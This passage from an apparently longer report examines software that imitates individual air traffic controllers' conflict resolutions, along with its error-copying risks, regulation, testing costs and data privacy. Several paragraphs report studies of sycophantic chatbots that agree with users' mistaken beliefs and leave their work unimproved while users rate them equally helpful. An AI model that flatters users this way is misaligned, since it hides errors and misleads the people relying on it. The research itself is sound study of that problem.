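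All the conflicts arose at a few crossing points in one sector, so a model could do well by learning what B usually does at each of them, without learning anything that would apply in another sector. Imitation also doesn't guarantee safety. When a predicted path came too close to the other aircraft, Guleria's software extended the detour half a mile at a time until the path was safe.

### How many recordings are enough?

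MAHALO had too few recordings of each controller. It had 36 per controller, spread over 16 bands of heading change, so each personal network had an average of only 2.25 examples per band. If the answer also includes which aircraft to choose, as in an example from Westin and colleagues, there are 32 possible answers and an average of just over one example of each. The Italian group model had 45 examples per band, which was enough for it to work adequately.

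Each controller also had only six attempts at each conflict. Suppose a controller prefers to pass behind and does so 60% of the time. Over six attempts, there is an 18% chance that this controller will pass ahead more often than behind, and a 28% chance of a tie. So almost half of such controllers would appear to have no preference or the opposite one.

Researchers can create extra examples by slightly altering copies of the real ones, as Guleria did. This makes a model less sensitive to small differences in the traffic, but the copies contain no new choices by the controller. Guleria thinks it would be more practical to train one model on data from all the controllers and then adjust it with each person's recordings, much as film and shopping sites adapt a general system to each customer. The personal recordings would then only need to show how that controller differs from the rest.

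Control centres already record every flight, and software could use these recordings as examples. *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers’ Policy to Resolve Conflicts* models controllers' decisions from real-world data. But Guleria and colleagues point out that recorded tracks contain no unresolved conflicts, because a controller has already dealt with them. To find a conflict, researchers have to estimate where the aircraft would have flown without the controller's instruction. They also have to decide whether a turn was meant to prevent a conflict, avoid a storm or shorten the route. Guleria and colleagues add that it is hard to identify one controller's strategy from such data. Researchers would at least need to know who was working in the sector at the time.

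A program has less to learn if conventional software finds the safe solutions and the program only ranks them. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, tested such a system in the JARVIS project in 2025. Its CORA tool (Conflict Resolution Advisory, not the older Eurocontrol tool of the same name) ranks the proposals of a conflict-resolution program made by Airbus. Controllers with more than ten years' experience managed traffic for three days under three conditions. ENAC describes the conditions in the first session as conflict detection alone, advice from a program trained on real controllers' decisions, and advice based on expert judgement. Comparing the two kinds of advice is useful because the kind based on expert judgement needs no recordings of controllers' decisions.

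### Why inconsistency limits accuracy

If a controller handles the same situation in different ways, that inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their choices, however many recordings it learns from. Suppose a controller sends one aircraft behind the other in 70% of cases and ahead in 30%, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. The best possible model always predicts "behind" and is right 70% of the time. In general, accuracy on a given conflict cannot exceed how often the controller makes their most common choice.

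The gain over a shared model also depends on another factor. The table compares two controllers who solve the same number of conflicts, assuming every model has enough data to perform as well as it can.

| First controller passes behind | Second controller passes behind | Personal models correct | Shared model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

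The controllers in the last row clearly differ, but personal models predict their choices no better than a shared model because the best guess for both is "behind". Personalisation improves a prediction only when people differ in their most common choice.

Van Rooijen and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.75) between how consistent their participants were and how well the networks predicted them. But they measured consistency in an unusual way. For type and direction, it was the share of all conflicts in which a participant used their most common command. Someone who always turned left in one kind of conflict and right in another would score as inconsistent despite being perfectly predictable.

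Controller B seems to have been a case like this. B moved the nearer aircraft in 57% of conflicts and the farther one in the rest, but the model predicted the choice 93% of the time, so most of the variation followed from the situation. Only variation that the inputs cannot explain limits a model's accuracy, so better inputs can raise that limit. The solution space diagram, for instance, shows a single moment. Some of van Rooijen's participants deliberately steered an aircraft towards a distant conflict while they solved a nearer one, planning to deal with the distant one later. A network that receives only the current diagram cannot represent that plan.

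Some people also change their strategy. The networks for two of van Rooijen's participants may have done badly because those participants adopted a new strategy in the final run, which the researchers had used as the test.

In the follow-up study *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) removed human variation by training improved networks on solutions from a simulation. The networks could accurately predict exact manoeuvres instead of choosing among coarse bands. This suggests that a diagram contains enough information for a network to copy a fixed rule. It does not show that the same networks would copy a person, whose choices are less regular and much slower to collect.

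### Does past behaviour reveal what a controller wants?

All these methods treat the recorded solution as the right answer. Guleria tested this assumption by showing 100 conflicts to controllers A and B. Each conflict came with three solutions in random order: the one the controller had recorded, the one their personal model predicted, and the other controller's. A often chose more than one solution, while B always chose only one.

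| Solution chosen, alone or with others | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Own recorded solution | 55% | 24% |
| Prediction of own model | 79% | 44% |
| The other controller's solution | 15% | 32% |

Guleria's summary of this exercise gives 97% for A's original strategy, 78% for A's predicted strategy and 68% for B. The 97% counts every conflict in which A chose either the recorded or the predicted solution, so these figures don't show that the two were almost equally popular. The 68% likewise adds together B's choices of the recorded and predicted solutions.

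The exercise is good evidence that A has a personal preference, because A chose B's solution alone in only 3% of conflicts. It is no evidence of a preference for B, because two of the three solutions represented B's style. Someone choosing at random would pick one of those two 67% of the time, and B did so 68% of the time. B is the less experienced controller from the previous section, who sometimes adopted the other controller's more efficient solutions.

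Both controllers chose the model's prediction more often than their own recorded solution, even though the model was trained to imitate such solutions. This is probably because a recording shows what a controller did once, perhaps on a bad attempt, while a model trained on hundreds of recordings predicts what the controller usually does. For the controller who passes behind 70% of the time, a replay of one past solution will match the next one in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), but a prediction of the usual choice will match it in 70%. If this is right, a good model could do better than the replays in MUFASA, a quarter of which the controllers rejected. But only two people took part, and the conflicts came from the same recordings as the training data, which may have helped the predictions.

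In a second experiment, Guleria asked six other controllers to rank three solutions to each of 20 conflicts. The controllers put the model's imitation first in 61% of the usable rankings, the solution with the shortest travel time in 23% and a compromise in 16%. They said they disliked the fastest solutions because these left so little separation. This experiment appears to be the Singapore comparison described in the previous section. If so, the imitation was not personal, because the participants did not include A or B and all saw the same conflicts. The model could at best have matched a style they shared. Each kind of solution also kept the same number and colour throughout, which could have helped participants recognise the kind they had liked before.

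Recorded behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what a controller wants from software, because the controller did all the work in the recordings. Someone who always turns one aircraft may do so only because instructing two crews takes longer. If software sent both instructions and watched both aircraft, the same person might prefer to turn both and save some distance, but software that imitated the recordings would never suggest this.

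Software can also estimate the controller's weights instead of copying the manoeuvres. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because the program works backwards from behaviour to the score that would explain it. Tran and colleagues mention the method but do not use it.

The cautious controller in the earlier crossing example accepted up to 0.47 miles of detour for each extra mile of separation, and so aimed for 8 miles of separation eight minutes before the conflict but only 5 miles four minutes before. A program that had learned only the 8-mile target from early conflicts would get the late one wrong. Learning the 0.47-mile limit instead would let it predict both targets, and recalculate the best solution if software took over giving the instructions. However, different weights can explain the same choices. A controller who aims for 8 miles may dislike thin margins, distrust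 the prediction or want less monitoring, and recordings of similar conflicts may never show which.

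## What is lost when the software agrees with the operator?

The better software gets at predicting what a controller will do, the less the controller can learn from its advice. Advice to turn an aircraft left is most useful to a controller who was about to do something unsafe and least useful to one who had already decided to make that turn, although the second controller is the most likely to accept it. The most serious objection to personalised advice is that a system that copies the controller will also copy the controller's mistakes.

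### What an independent adviser can catch

Suppose a controller and an adviser each judge whether a planned turn will keep two aircraft 5 miles apart, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. This rate is invented and far too high for real controllers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the adviser only imitates the controller, it makes the same errors, so both are wrong in 5% of cases. The table gives the numbers for 10,000 conflicts.

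| Adviser | Both wrong | Only the controller wrong | Only the adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| Repeats half of the controller's errors | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Imitates the controller perfectly | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The independent adviser disagrees with 475 of the controller's 500 wrong judgements, so the controller gets a chance to correct 95% of them. The perfect imitator provides no such chance because it agrees with all 500.

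The controller still has to use it. The independent adviser is also wrong in 475 cases where the controller was right, so the two disagree 950 times and each is right in half of those. If the controller settles a share *r* of the disagreements correctly, the number of errors left is

*25 + 950 × (1 − r)*

A controller who settles disagreements with the software by tossing a coin ends up with 500 errors, as many as without the software, while one who settles 80% of them correctly ends up with 215. A second opinion therefore helps only if the controller looks again when the two disagree and usually finds the right answer.

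Agreement is also informative when the adviser is independent. When the adviser and the controller give the same answer, it is right in 9,025 of 9,050 cases, or 99.7%. When an imitator agrees, the answer is right 95% of the time, the same as without the advice. A controller who mistakes an imitator for an independent adviser will think the risk of error is about 0.3% when it is 5%, about 18 times as high.

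*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines a similar problem with chatbots. In its model, a perfectly rational user sees examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis rather than drawn from the real world. The user can grow more certain of a mistaken idea because contradicting evidence never appears.

### Which mistakes would a personal model copy?

Westin had intended the MUFASA advisories to replay each controller's solutions exactly. But in early trials, controllers sometimes solved the original conflict and caused a second one with another aircraft. The researchers therefore kept as much of each solution as they could without creating a new conflict. Software that learned from recordings by itself would need similar screening to avoid copying controllers' mistakes.

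A single slip, such as turning the wrong aircraft while distracted, would have little influence on a model trained on many recordings. But if the controller always underestimates the effect of a strong wind, the error is in every recording, and the model will learn it as if it were a preference.

Westin similarly argues that a model of an expert's judgement can be more reliable than the expert, because it applies the expert's rules every time, but it cannot account for anything outside those rules. Imitation can therefore remove careless slips while keeping misconceptions. This makes it poorly suited to giving a second opinion, because without help people are less likely to notice their misconceptions than their slips.

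Recordings also contain few rare events. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* gives the example of self-driving cars that learn by imitating human drivers, who may not always behave ideally and may never demonstrate how to recover from a mistake. A controller's recordings could easily have the same gap.

### Why errors overlap even without imitation

The figure of 0.25% is too optimistic for any real adviser, partly because some conflicts are harder than others for both people and software. Suppose that 90% of conflicts are easy and 10% are hard, and that the controller and the adviser each err in 2% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Each still errs in 5% of cases overall. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 1.06% of cases, more than four times the original figure.

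The controller and the software may also rely on the same faulty data. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, examine the positions that aircraft broadcast, which can be off by up to 7.5 nautical miles. An algorithm that uses a wrong position may recommend a turn into a gap that does not exist. A solution space diagram drawn from the same data will show the same false gap, so a controller who checks the advice against the diagram will find that the two match. The only clue is that the diagram does not line up with the aircraft's position on radar.

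Finally, people's judgements change once they have seen the advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people, none recruited as controllers, to judge whether pairs of aircraft would conflict. Each person made 2,400 judgements, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

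Without the aid, participants were right in 89% of cases. Correct advice raised this to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Accuracy fell with wrong advice even though participants knew that the aid made mistakes and that they would lose more of their bonus by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice.

If wrong advice had not affected participants, they and the aid would both have been wrong in about 1.1% of cases, but the actual figure was 2.7%. The aid still helped on balance, as participants were right about 92% of the time with it, though this is only slightly better than the aid's own 90%.

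Strickland and colleagues explain the results with a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up until one reaches a threshold. The advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. Participants therefore still had to look at the aircraft before answering. But when the advice was wrong, they took longer to reach the correct answer (2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02). Those who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice.

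### Do people follow wrong advice on how to solve a conflict?

Strickland's participants only had to detect conflicts. Borst and colleagues tested wrong advice on how to resolve them, with 16 students and staff at Delft who knew the solution space diagram but had never worked as controllers. In some runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four advisories wrong. Participants knew position errors could occur. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out.

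Participants often accepted the wrong advice. Only three rejected all or nearly all of it, and two never rejected any. Half of the participants had a display that highlighted which aircraft caused each blocked area of the diagram. They rejected more of the wrong advice than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

Not all of these acceptances show misplaced trust. Participants could steer an aircraft themselves only after it had received an advisory, and they often pressed "accept" to get control of it. They also agreed less with the advice in runs with a faulty position report, so some probably noticed that something was wrong.

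Neither experiment compared wrong advice that matched the participant's own plan with wrong advice that did not. A personal model could make the first kind more common.

### Acceptance that does not depend on reliability

Westin treats this as an ethical problem. Conformance can raise trust and acceptance however reliable the system is, so familiar advice may hide poor performance. Westin thinks people's attitudes towards a system should reflect its reliability, and asks whether it is acceptable for designers to influence someone's behaviour in this way, even when the system imitates that person. Operators might expect too much of such a system, stop checking it, and lose trust in it sharply when it fails. Westin also considers that people might instead treat a system that behaves like a person more as they treat other people, and so become less complacent.

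In MUFASA, controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' equally safe ones. But they knew that all the advice was safe, so the experiment could not show whether they would also accept unsafe advice because it matched their own way of solving conflicts.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. For cases in which the expert was wrong both times, the researchers calculated the weight of the prediction and of the expert's first estimate in the final estimate.

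| AI prediction | Weight of the prediction | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| Further from the expert's first estimate | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

When the prediction repeated the experts' own error, they gave it more weight and felt more confident about the result. These weights are less certain than they look, for two reasons. Rosbach and colleagues selected cases that had ended in error, which made them more likely to find experts following bad advice. It is also hard to tell which of two similar estimates a person is following.

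Half the images came with a ten-second timer. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI but were slightly less influenced by whether its prediction resembled their own estimate. Controllers also accept more advice in busy traffic. If they react as the pathologists did, time pressure will make them more likely to follow wrong advice of any kind, including advice that a colleague would have given.

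### Does a chatbot that agrees with its user make decisions worse?

Researchers have recently studied the same problem in chatbots, and they call the tendency to agree too readily with the user sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that supported their mistaken beliefs and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

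With the correcting chatbot, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average. With the agreeing one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and only seven of the 24 described a difference in how readily the chatbots agreed with them. Westin fears this outcome, in which people like a worse system as much as a better one because they cannot see that it performs worse.

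The everyday risk is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. The researchers gave a program the list of faults so that it could identify each student's misconceptions, and designed one chatbot to support those misconceptions and the other to correct them. An ordinary chatbot would not always detect that the user was wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, including forecasting, investing and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to one of two chatbots, one set up to resemble ordinary consumer products and the other told to be more supportive.

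The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's initial leaning in 62% of its arguments, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more supportive chatbot brought people together less, but did not push them significantly further apart than if they had decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

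Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because its answers still contained useful information. Even a biased adviser can mention a fact or objection the user overlooked. A resolution advisory that perfectly imitates the controller can't do this, because it contains only the manoeuvre the controller would have chosen anyway. Bo's agreeing chatbot is a better comparison for that kind of advice. The benefit seems to depend on how much the system adds to what the user already knows, and a system can add a lot while agreeing with the user most of the time.

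### Can software share a controller's preferences without the mistakes?

One reply to the objection is to personalise only the part of the decision that has no wrong answer. The software would apply the same safety checks for every controller and use the personal model only to choose among solutions that pass. In the example above, suppose that these checks catch 95% of unsafe turns, whoever planned them. An unsafe turn would then get past both the controller and the checks in only 0.25% of cases, even if the personal model imitated the controller perfectly.

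This arrangement could make a second opinion more useful than an impersonal one. Suppose that an independent adviser also prefers a different safe solution in 3,000 of the 10,000 conflicts. The controller now faces 3,950 disagreements, and only 475 of them, about one in eight, reveal a mistake by the controller. After enough harmless disagreements, the controller may stop looking closely. A personal model that removed the 3,000 differences of preference would leave 950 disagreements, half of which would reveal a mistake. (A model that predicted preferences badly would leave many of the harmless ones in place.)

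The check can only test what its designers have defined, so it may pass a turn that keeps aircraft 5 miles apart but leaves the next sector with an awkward problem. It can also use the same faulty data as everything else on the screen. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues recommend showing checks for other traffic and weather beside each proposal, and having a backup system that uses a different algorithm or data source. They also warn that controllers who rely too much on AI may miss situations that need immediate action.

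Guleria tested part of this idea with the program that lengthened an imitated detour until it was safe, but did not measure whether controllers who use such a program catch more of their own mistakes. Pham and colleagues only propose a design.

Supporters of personalisation can also reply that advice can't correct errors if controllers ignore it. A controller who ignores half of an independent adviser's warnings loses half of the 475 chances to correct a mistake. But this argument only supports advice that is at least partly independent, because a perfect imitator provides no such chances however often the controller uses it. Nobody has shown that personalised advice leads controllers to catch more errors. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how often controllers accept advice, and a controller who reads an advisory and rejects it has still had a second opinion.

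Westin suggests that personalised advice may be most beneficial when a system is new. The system could start with familiar advice so that controllers accept it, then gradually introduce better solutions for them to learn from. This would deliberately use the effect that Westin finds ethically troubling, although controllers might not object if they knew about the plan.

The system could also follow the controller's preferences by default and advise against them when the stakes are high. Westin argues that a good conformal system would be well placed to do this. Imitating a controller in a new situation requires knowing the controller's style and how it applies there, so the system should also be able to explain why that style is unsuitable and recommend an alternative. But a model that has only learned to predict a controller's choices has no standard for criticising them, and would need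 one from elsewhere, such as the common safety check.

No experiment with controllers has tested a system that objects in this way. Bo's correcting chatbot comes close, because it was designed to behave like the agreeing one when the student was right and to differ only when the student was wrong. Students did much better with it, but it had help from a program that had the answers. One student still dismissed a correct warning, left the fault in place and rated the chatbot unreliable because of the warning. A controller would have minutes at most to decide whether a rare objection was a real warning or a fault in a system that usually agreed.

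## What does a separate model for each controller cost a control centre?

Personalised advice is tailored to one controller, but controllers work in teams. The planning controller, controllers in neighbouring sectors and the colleague who takes over at the end of a shift all need some idea of what the tactical controller will do next. MUFASA and MAHALO measured controllers one at a time, so they can't show whether personalised advice makes a controller harder for colleagues to predict.

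### A handover in the middle of a conflict

In this invented example, A and B are again on a symmetrical crossing, with A flying east and B flying north, both at 450 knots, and a CPA of zero. Maria's software advises turning A right by 14 degrees, to pass 8 miles behind B. She agrees, and the planning controller tells the next sector to expect A a little south of its route. With the crossing point six minutes away, Maria briefs Tom and hands over her position. When Tom logs in, the software loads his model and the advice changes to turning B left, behind A.

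Both solutions are safe, but Tom can't tell whether the traffic has changed or only the model. If he follows the briefing, he has to reject an advisory in his first minute. If he follows the advisory, the planning controller has to call the next sector again. If he spends a minute deciding, the turn he needs grows from 14 degrees to 17.

The two solutions can also cancel each other out. Suppose Maria gave A its turn by radio just before she left and forgot to enter it in the system. Tom's software still predicts a conflict and advises turning B left by the same angle θ. The velocity of A relative to B is then

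*v(cos θ, −sin θ) − v(−sin θ, cos θ) = v(cos θ + sin θ) × (1, −1)*

This points in the same direction whatever θ is, including zero, so the CPA is zero again. A shared model would have advised turning A, and Tom would only have repeated an instruction. A shared model would therefore remove one way of making this mistake, though controllers can already make it without any software, and Tom might well notice A turning.

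The Shannon data allow a rough estimate of how often two controllers' models might clash. In the conflict with the clearest split, seven of the 16 controllers favoured passing ahead and five favoured passing behind, so 35 of the 120 possible pairs of controllers (29%) had opposite habits. Some of those apparent habits were probably due to chance, so 29% is likely to be too high for most traffic.

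Colleagues already cope with these differences, which exist without personal models. The centre mainly loses the benefit of a shared adviser that would offer everyone in the room the same solution. The software could keep Maria's solutions on screen until Tom has dealt with the conflicts she briefed him on, but he would be getting someone else's advice when he knows the traffic least.

Software may also have no information about what the team has agreed. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of plans its assistant cannot fully represent, such as a deliberate delay in giving an instruction, or a transfer still being negotiated with the next sector. A model of Tom's past choices cannot fully represent these plans either.

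### What a regulator expects for one model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the evidence it has in mind in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. EASA (2026) would have an authority ask:

- what the system is for, where its limits lie and what nobody should use it for
- how the developer selected and labelled the data, and whether they represent real operations
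- how the model performs in normal, abnormal and borderline cases, and how this supports the safety assessment
- whether the human can realistically override it
- how the operator will detect declining performance after it enters service

EASA also expects configuration control, which means knowing which version is running and what changed since the last one. The effort should match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. EASA's levels differ from those in the European automation roadmap. At EASA's Level 1 the software assists a human decision, which looks like the right level for advice that waits for the controller's consent. At Level 2 the software decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and this seems to include advice that takes effect unless the controller vetoes it.

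Much of this is still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover Levels 1 and 2 and include supervised learning, the method behind Guleria's models of individual controllers. EASA first included reinforcement learning in its guidance in June 2026, when it released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026).

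AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Aviación al Día said it would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation, but EASA's September list of recent work does not include it. A control centre planning personal models in late 2026 therefore has general drafts but probably no rules for its own field, although Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* names conflict detection and resolution as one of the agency's use cases.

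### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act applies to air traffic control mainly through aviation law. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 108 amends aviation law, including the parts on air traffic management, so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes rules for AI systems that are "safety components". The article took effect on 27 July 2026, but a centre's practical duties will come from the aviation rules that follow.

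A few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in listed sectors that have their own safety laws. The list apparently covers aviation only for drones, so even those articles may not apply to an advisory tool for controllers.

The design of such a tool may determine whether it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only to assist users or improve efficiency does not have a safety function.

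Software that finds conflict-free turns seems to qualify. A personal model that only ranks turns that have already passed a common safety check looks more like user assistance. A developer could therefore argue that the personal model should be regulated more lightly, but a regulator might reply that a bad ranking can still endanger aircraft if the safety check misses an unsafe turn.

### From one model to 300

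Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model proposes an unacceptable manoeuvre in fewer than one conflict in 1,000. If the model makes no such proposal in *n* independent tests, *n* has to satisfy

*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

which takes about 3,000 tests. For 300 personal models that makes 900,000. Being 95% confident about all 300 at once takes about 8,700 tests each, or 2.6 million altogether.

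Computers can run simulated conflicts at little cost, but people have to examine the failures, and even good models sometimes fail. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. With 300 such models, engineers would have to investigate about 78.

A centre could ask the regulator to approve the training procedure and an automatic acceptance test instead of every model. This is harder because EASA holds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process, and 300 controllers would supply 300 different sets of data. A safety check shared by all the models is more promising. The centre has to prove it only once, and each personal model then needs less evidence of its own, though still some.

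### Models that keep learning

If a model keeps learning after approval, the version in use is no longer the one that was tested. If 300 models each update once a month, the centre has 3,600 new versions a year, and repeating 3,000 tests on each would take 10.8 million tests. A centre could instead freeze the models and release tested updates once or twice a year, but between updates the advice would not reflect changes in how each controller works.

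Learning in service also contaminates the data. The controller in the earlier example passes behind in 70% of cases when left alone. If the model always advises "behind", and the controller accepts that advice in half the cases where they would have preferred "ahead", the record will show "behind" in 85% of cases. The model then appears more accurate because its advice has changed the decisions it is judged against. To avoid this, the centre would have to keep collecting some decisions that controllers make without advice.

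*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for railways, power grids and air traffic that learns continually from the operator's actions. Another function monitors for unusual behaviour, and a regulatory officer checks that decisions comply with agreed standards. No officer could review a turn that a pilot needs within two minutes, so in tactical control the compliance check would have to be automatic or happen afterwards.

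### How CODA kept adaptation governable

The European project CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) worked on an assistant that changes how much it does during a shift, based on the traffic and the controller's condition rather than personal style. It handles routine tasks such as reminders about transponder codes, and leaves conflict detection and resolution to the controller. It also does not take over tasks for a flight that may be in conflict.

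The assistant has three modes. In Manual it only informs. In Proactive-Light it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong it takes the task and notifies the controller, who can veto this. The mode depends on traffic, task load and the controller's mental state, which other software estimates from signals such as heart activity. The assistant rates each of these from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

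*score = w₁ × current rating + w₂ × predicted rating, where w₁ + w₂ = 1*

The highest of the three scores is used. With equal weights, medium traffic now and heavy traffic soon give a score of 2.5. To prevent constant switching, the threshold for stepping up is higher than the one for stepping down, and the score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before a switch. If the thresholds were 2.5 and 1.5, a fall from 2.5 to 2 would not cause a switch.

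Six ratings with three values each give 729 possible situations. Veyrié and colleagues also reduced these to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through the tree has at most four questions, so there are at most 16 rules, which engineers and controllers can read. The system can log which score crossed which threshold, so an investigator can reconstruct why it changed mode.

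Mistakes are much easier to find in rules this short than in 300 neural networks. Under one published rule, the assistant drops from Proactive-Light to Manual if it loses the mental-state estimate. Under another, it moves from Manual to Proactive-Light whenever traffic is heavy. A sensor failure in heavy traffic could therefore switch the assistant's offers off and soon afterwards on again.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors, took part in the project's three workshops. The two at the last workshop thought five seconds was far too short for a veto and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to be able to take a task back any time before the assistant started it, to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, and to have a symbol beside anything CODA had changed. With a similar symbol, Tom could have seen that his advice came from a different model.

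A system for personalised conflict advice could use the same log, veto and symbols, but listing every situation would be harder because distances, speeds and angles vary continuously. Veyrié and colleagues describe a design without measuring its effect on performance, and they think that conflict management would need its own hazard analysis.

### Costs that grow with the number of controllers

A centre pays only once, however many controllers it employs, for things such as the program that finds safe solutions, the shared safety check, the display, and the software that trains and tests models. Other costs recur for each controller.

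Recording time is the easiest part to estimate. If a personal model needs about 600 conflicts, as in Guleria's work, and each takes two and a half minutes to run, as in MAHALO, each controller spends 25 hours in the simulator, not counting breaks or briefings. The table assumes that 5% of a centre's controllers are new each year and that one sector change a year requires a fifth of the staff to record 100 new conflicts each.

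| Controller hours spent on recordings | 50 controllers | 300 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Building the first models | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| Newcomers, each year | 63 | 375 |
| Sector change, each year | 42 | 250 |

A shared model needs recordings too, but not necessarily more for each new controller. Many centres are also short of controllers' time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify controllers' capacity to monitor traffic as the main limit on how many flights an airspace can handle.

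Changes to sectors and procedures cause problems beyond the extra hours they require. If the centre moves the crossing points that models like Guleria's have learned, every personal model for the sector may go out of date on the same day, before any controller has formed habits in the new layout. The centre can record simulator sessions before the change, while controllers are still learning the layout, or wait to collect data from normal shifts. A controller who meets ten usable conflicts a shift would need 60 shifts to supply 600. Until there is enough data, the software has to use shared advice, so the centre must maintain a shared model too.

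Trainees have the same difficulty for longer. Their recordings mix their own choices with mistakes and their instructor's corrections, and a model built early could repeat habits they should be losing. It would also make assessment harder, because an examiner couldn't easily tell whether a trainee had found a solution or accepted a familiar one from the model. Shared advice, or none, seems safer until they qualify. Preserving skills is a concern for experienced staff too, and the controllers in the CODA workshops recommended moderate use of the assistant for that reason.

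### Who may see a controller's record?

A personal model requires a record of one named employee's decisions, including the slow and mistaken ones. The July 2026 regulation leaves the EU's general data-protection law in force for such data. Waller also lists personal data privacy as part of EASA's ethics assessment.

Several people would have reasons to look at a controller's recordings. An engineer needs them to find out why a model failed, and a regulator may want to check how the developer selected them. After an incident, an investigator could check whether the controller's turn was typical. A manager could compare how much extra distance each controller's solutions add. Controllers might also want their own recordings to look for biases, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that software show people their own patterns for this purpose.

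The measures that keep an adaptive system accountable add to the record kept on each controller. CODA logs when a controller vetoes or takes back a task, and it can change mode based on an estimate of fatigue or stress. Controllers in the last workshop didn't object to all sharing of such data, since they suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue. They preferred to see only essential alerts about their own condition.

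A centre would have to agree on who can access the recordings, how long to keep them and how they may be used before it started recording. With separate models, it can delete a departing controller's model without affecting anyone else's, while removing one person's influence from a shared model may require retraining it. Access rules also affect accuracy, because a controller who expects a manager to review the recordings may use textbook solutions during data collection, and the model would then learn those instead of the controller's own.

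## What can be done instead of building a model for each controller?

A centre that cannot justify 300 models can reduce disagreement in other ways. It can build one model for each group of similar controllers, offer several solutions, or show every safe option and recommend none. It can also let controllers adjust a shared optimiser, or use software that solves conflicts in ways they recognise.

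*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) separates two reasons for rejecting advice. The controller may not understand what the software is doing and why, or may understand it but prefer a different solution. In the second case, the controller and the software may differ over the separation margin, which aircraft to move, when to act, or the later steps of a plan. Each alternative to building individual models helps with only some of these differences.

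### One model for each group

If some controllers usually send an aircraft behind the other and the rest usually send it ahead, the centre could train one model on each group's pooled recordings. With MAHALO's Italian recordings, two equal groups would each have had about 22 examples for each band of heading change, compared with about two for a personal network.

A few recorded conflicts are enough to assign a new controller to a group. If controllers in one group send one aircraft behind the other in 80% of conflicts, and controllers in the second group do so in 20%, an assignment based on five conflicts will be correct 94% of the time. Guleria's personal models used about 600 conflicts.

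Grouping controllers saves less if they differ in several unrelated ways. Four two-way preferences (behind or ahead, one aircraft or both, heading or level, wide or narrow margin) make 16 groups. A centre with 50 controllers would have about three people in each group, which is close to building a model for each controller. MAHALO divided its controllers by the separation they usually kept between aircraft, but only afterwards, to analyse their reactions, so it did not test advice made for such groups.

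Group models don't account for differences between controllers in the same group, or for a controller who solves the same conflict differently from one day to the next. The advice can also still change when a controller hands over to someone from a different group.

### A short list of options

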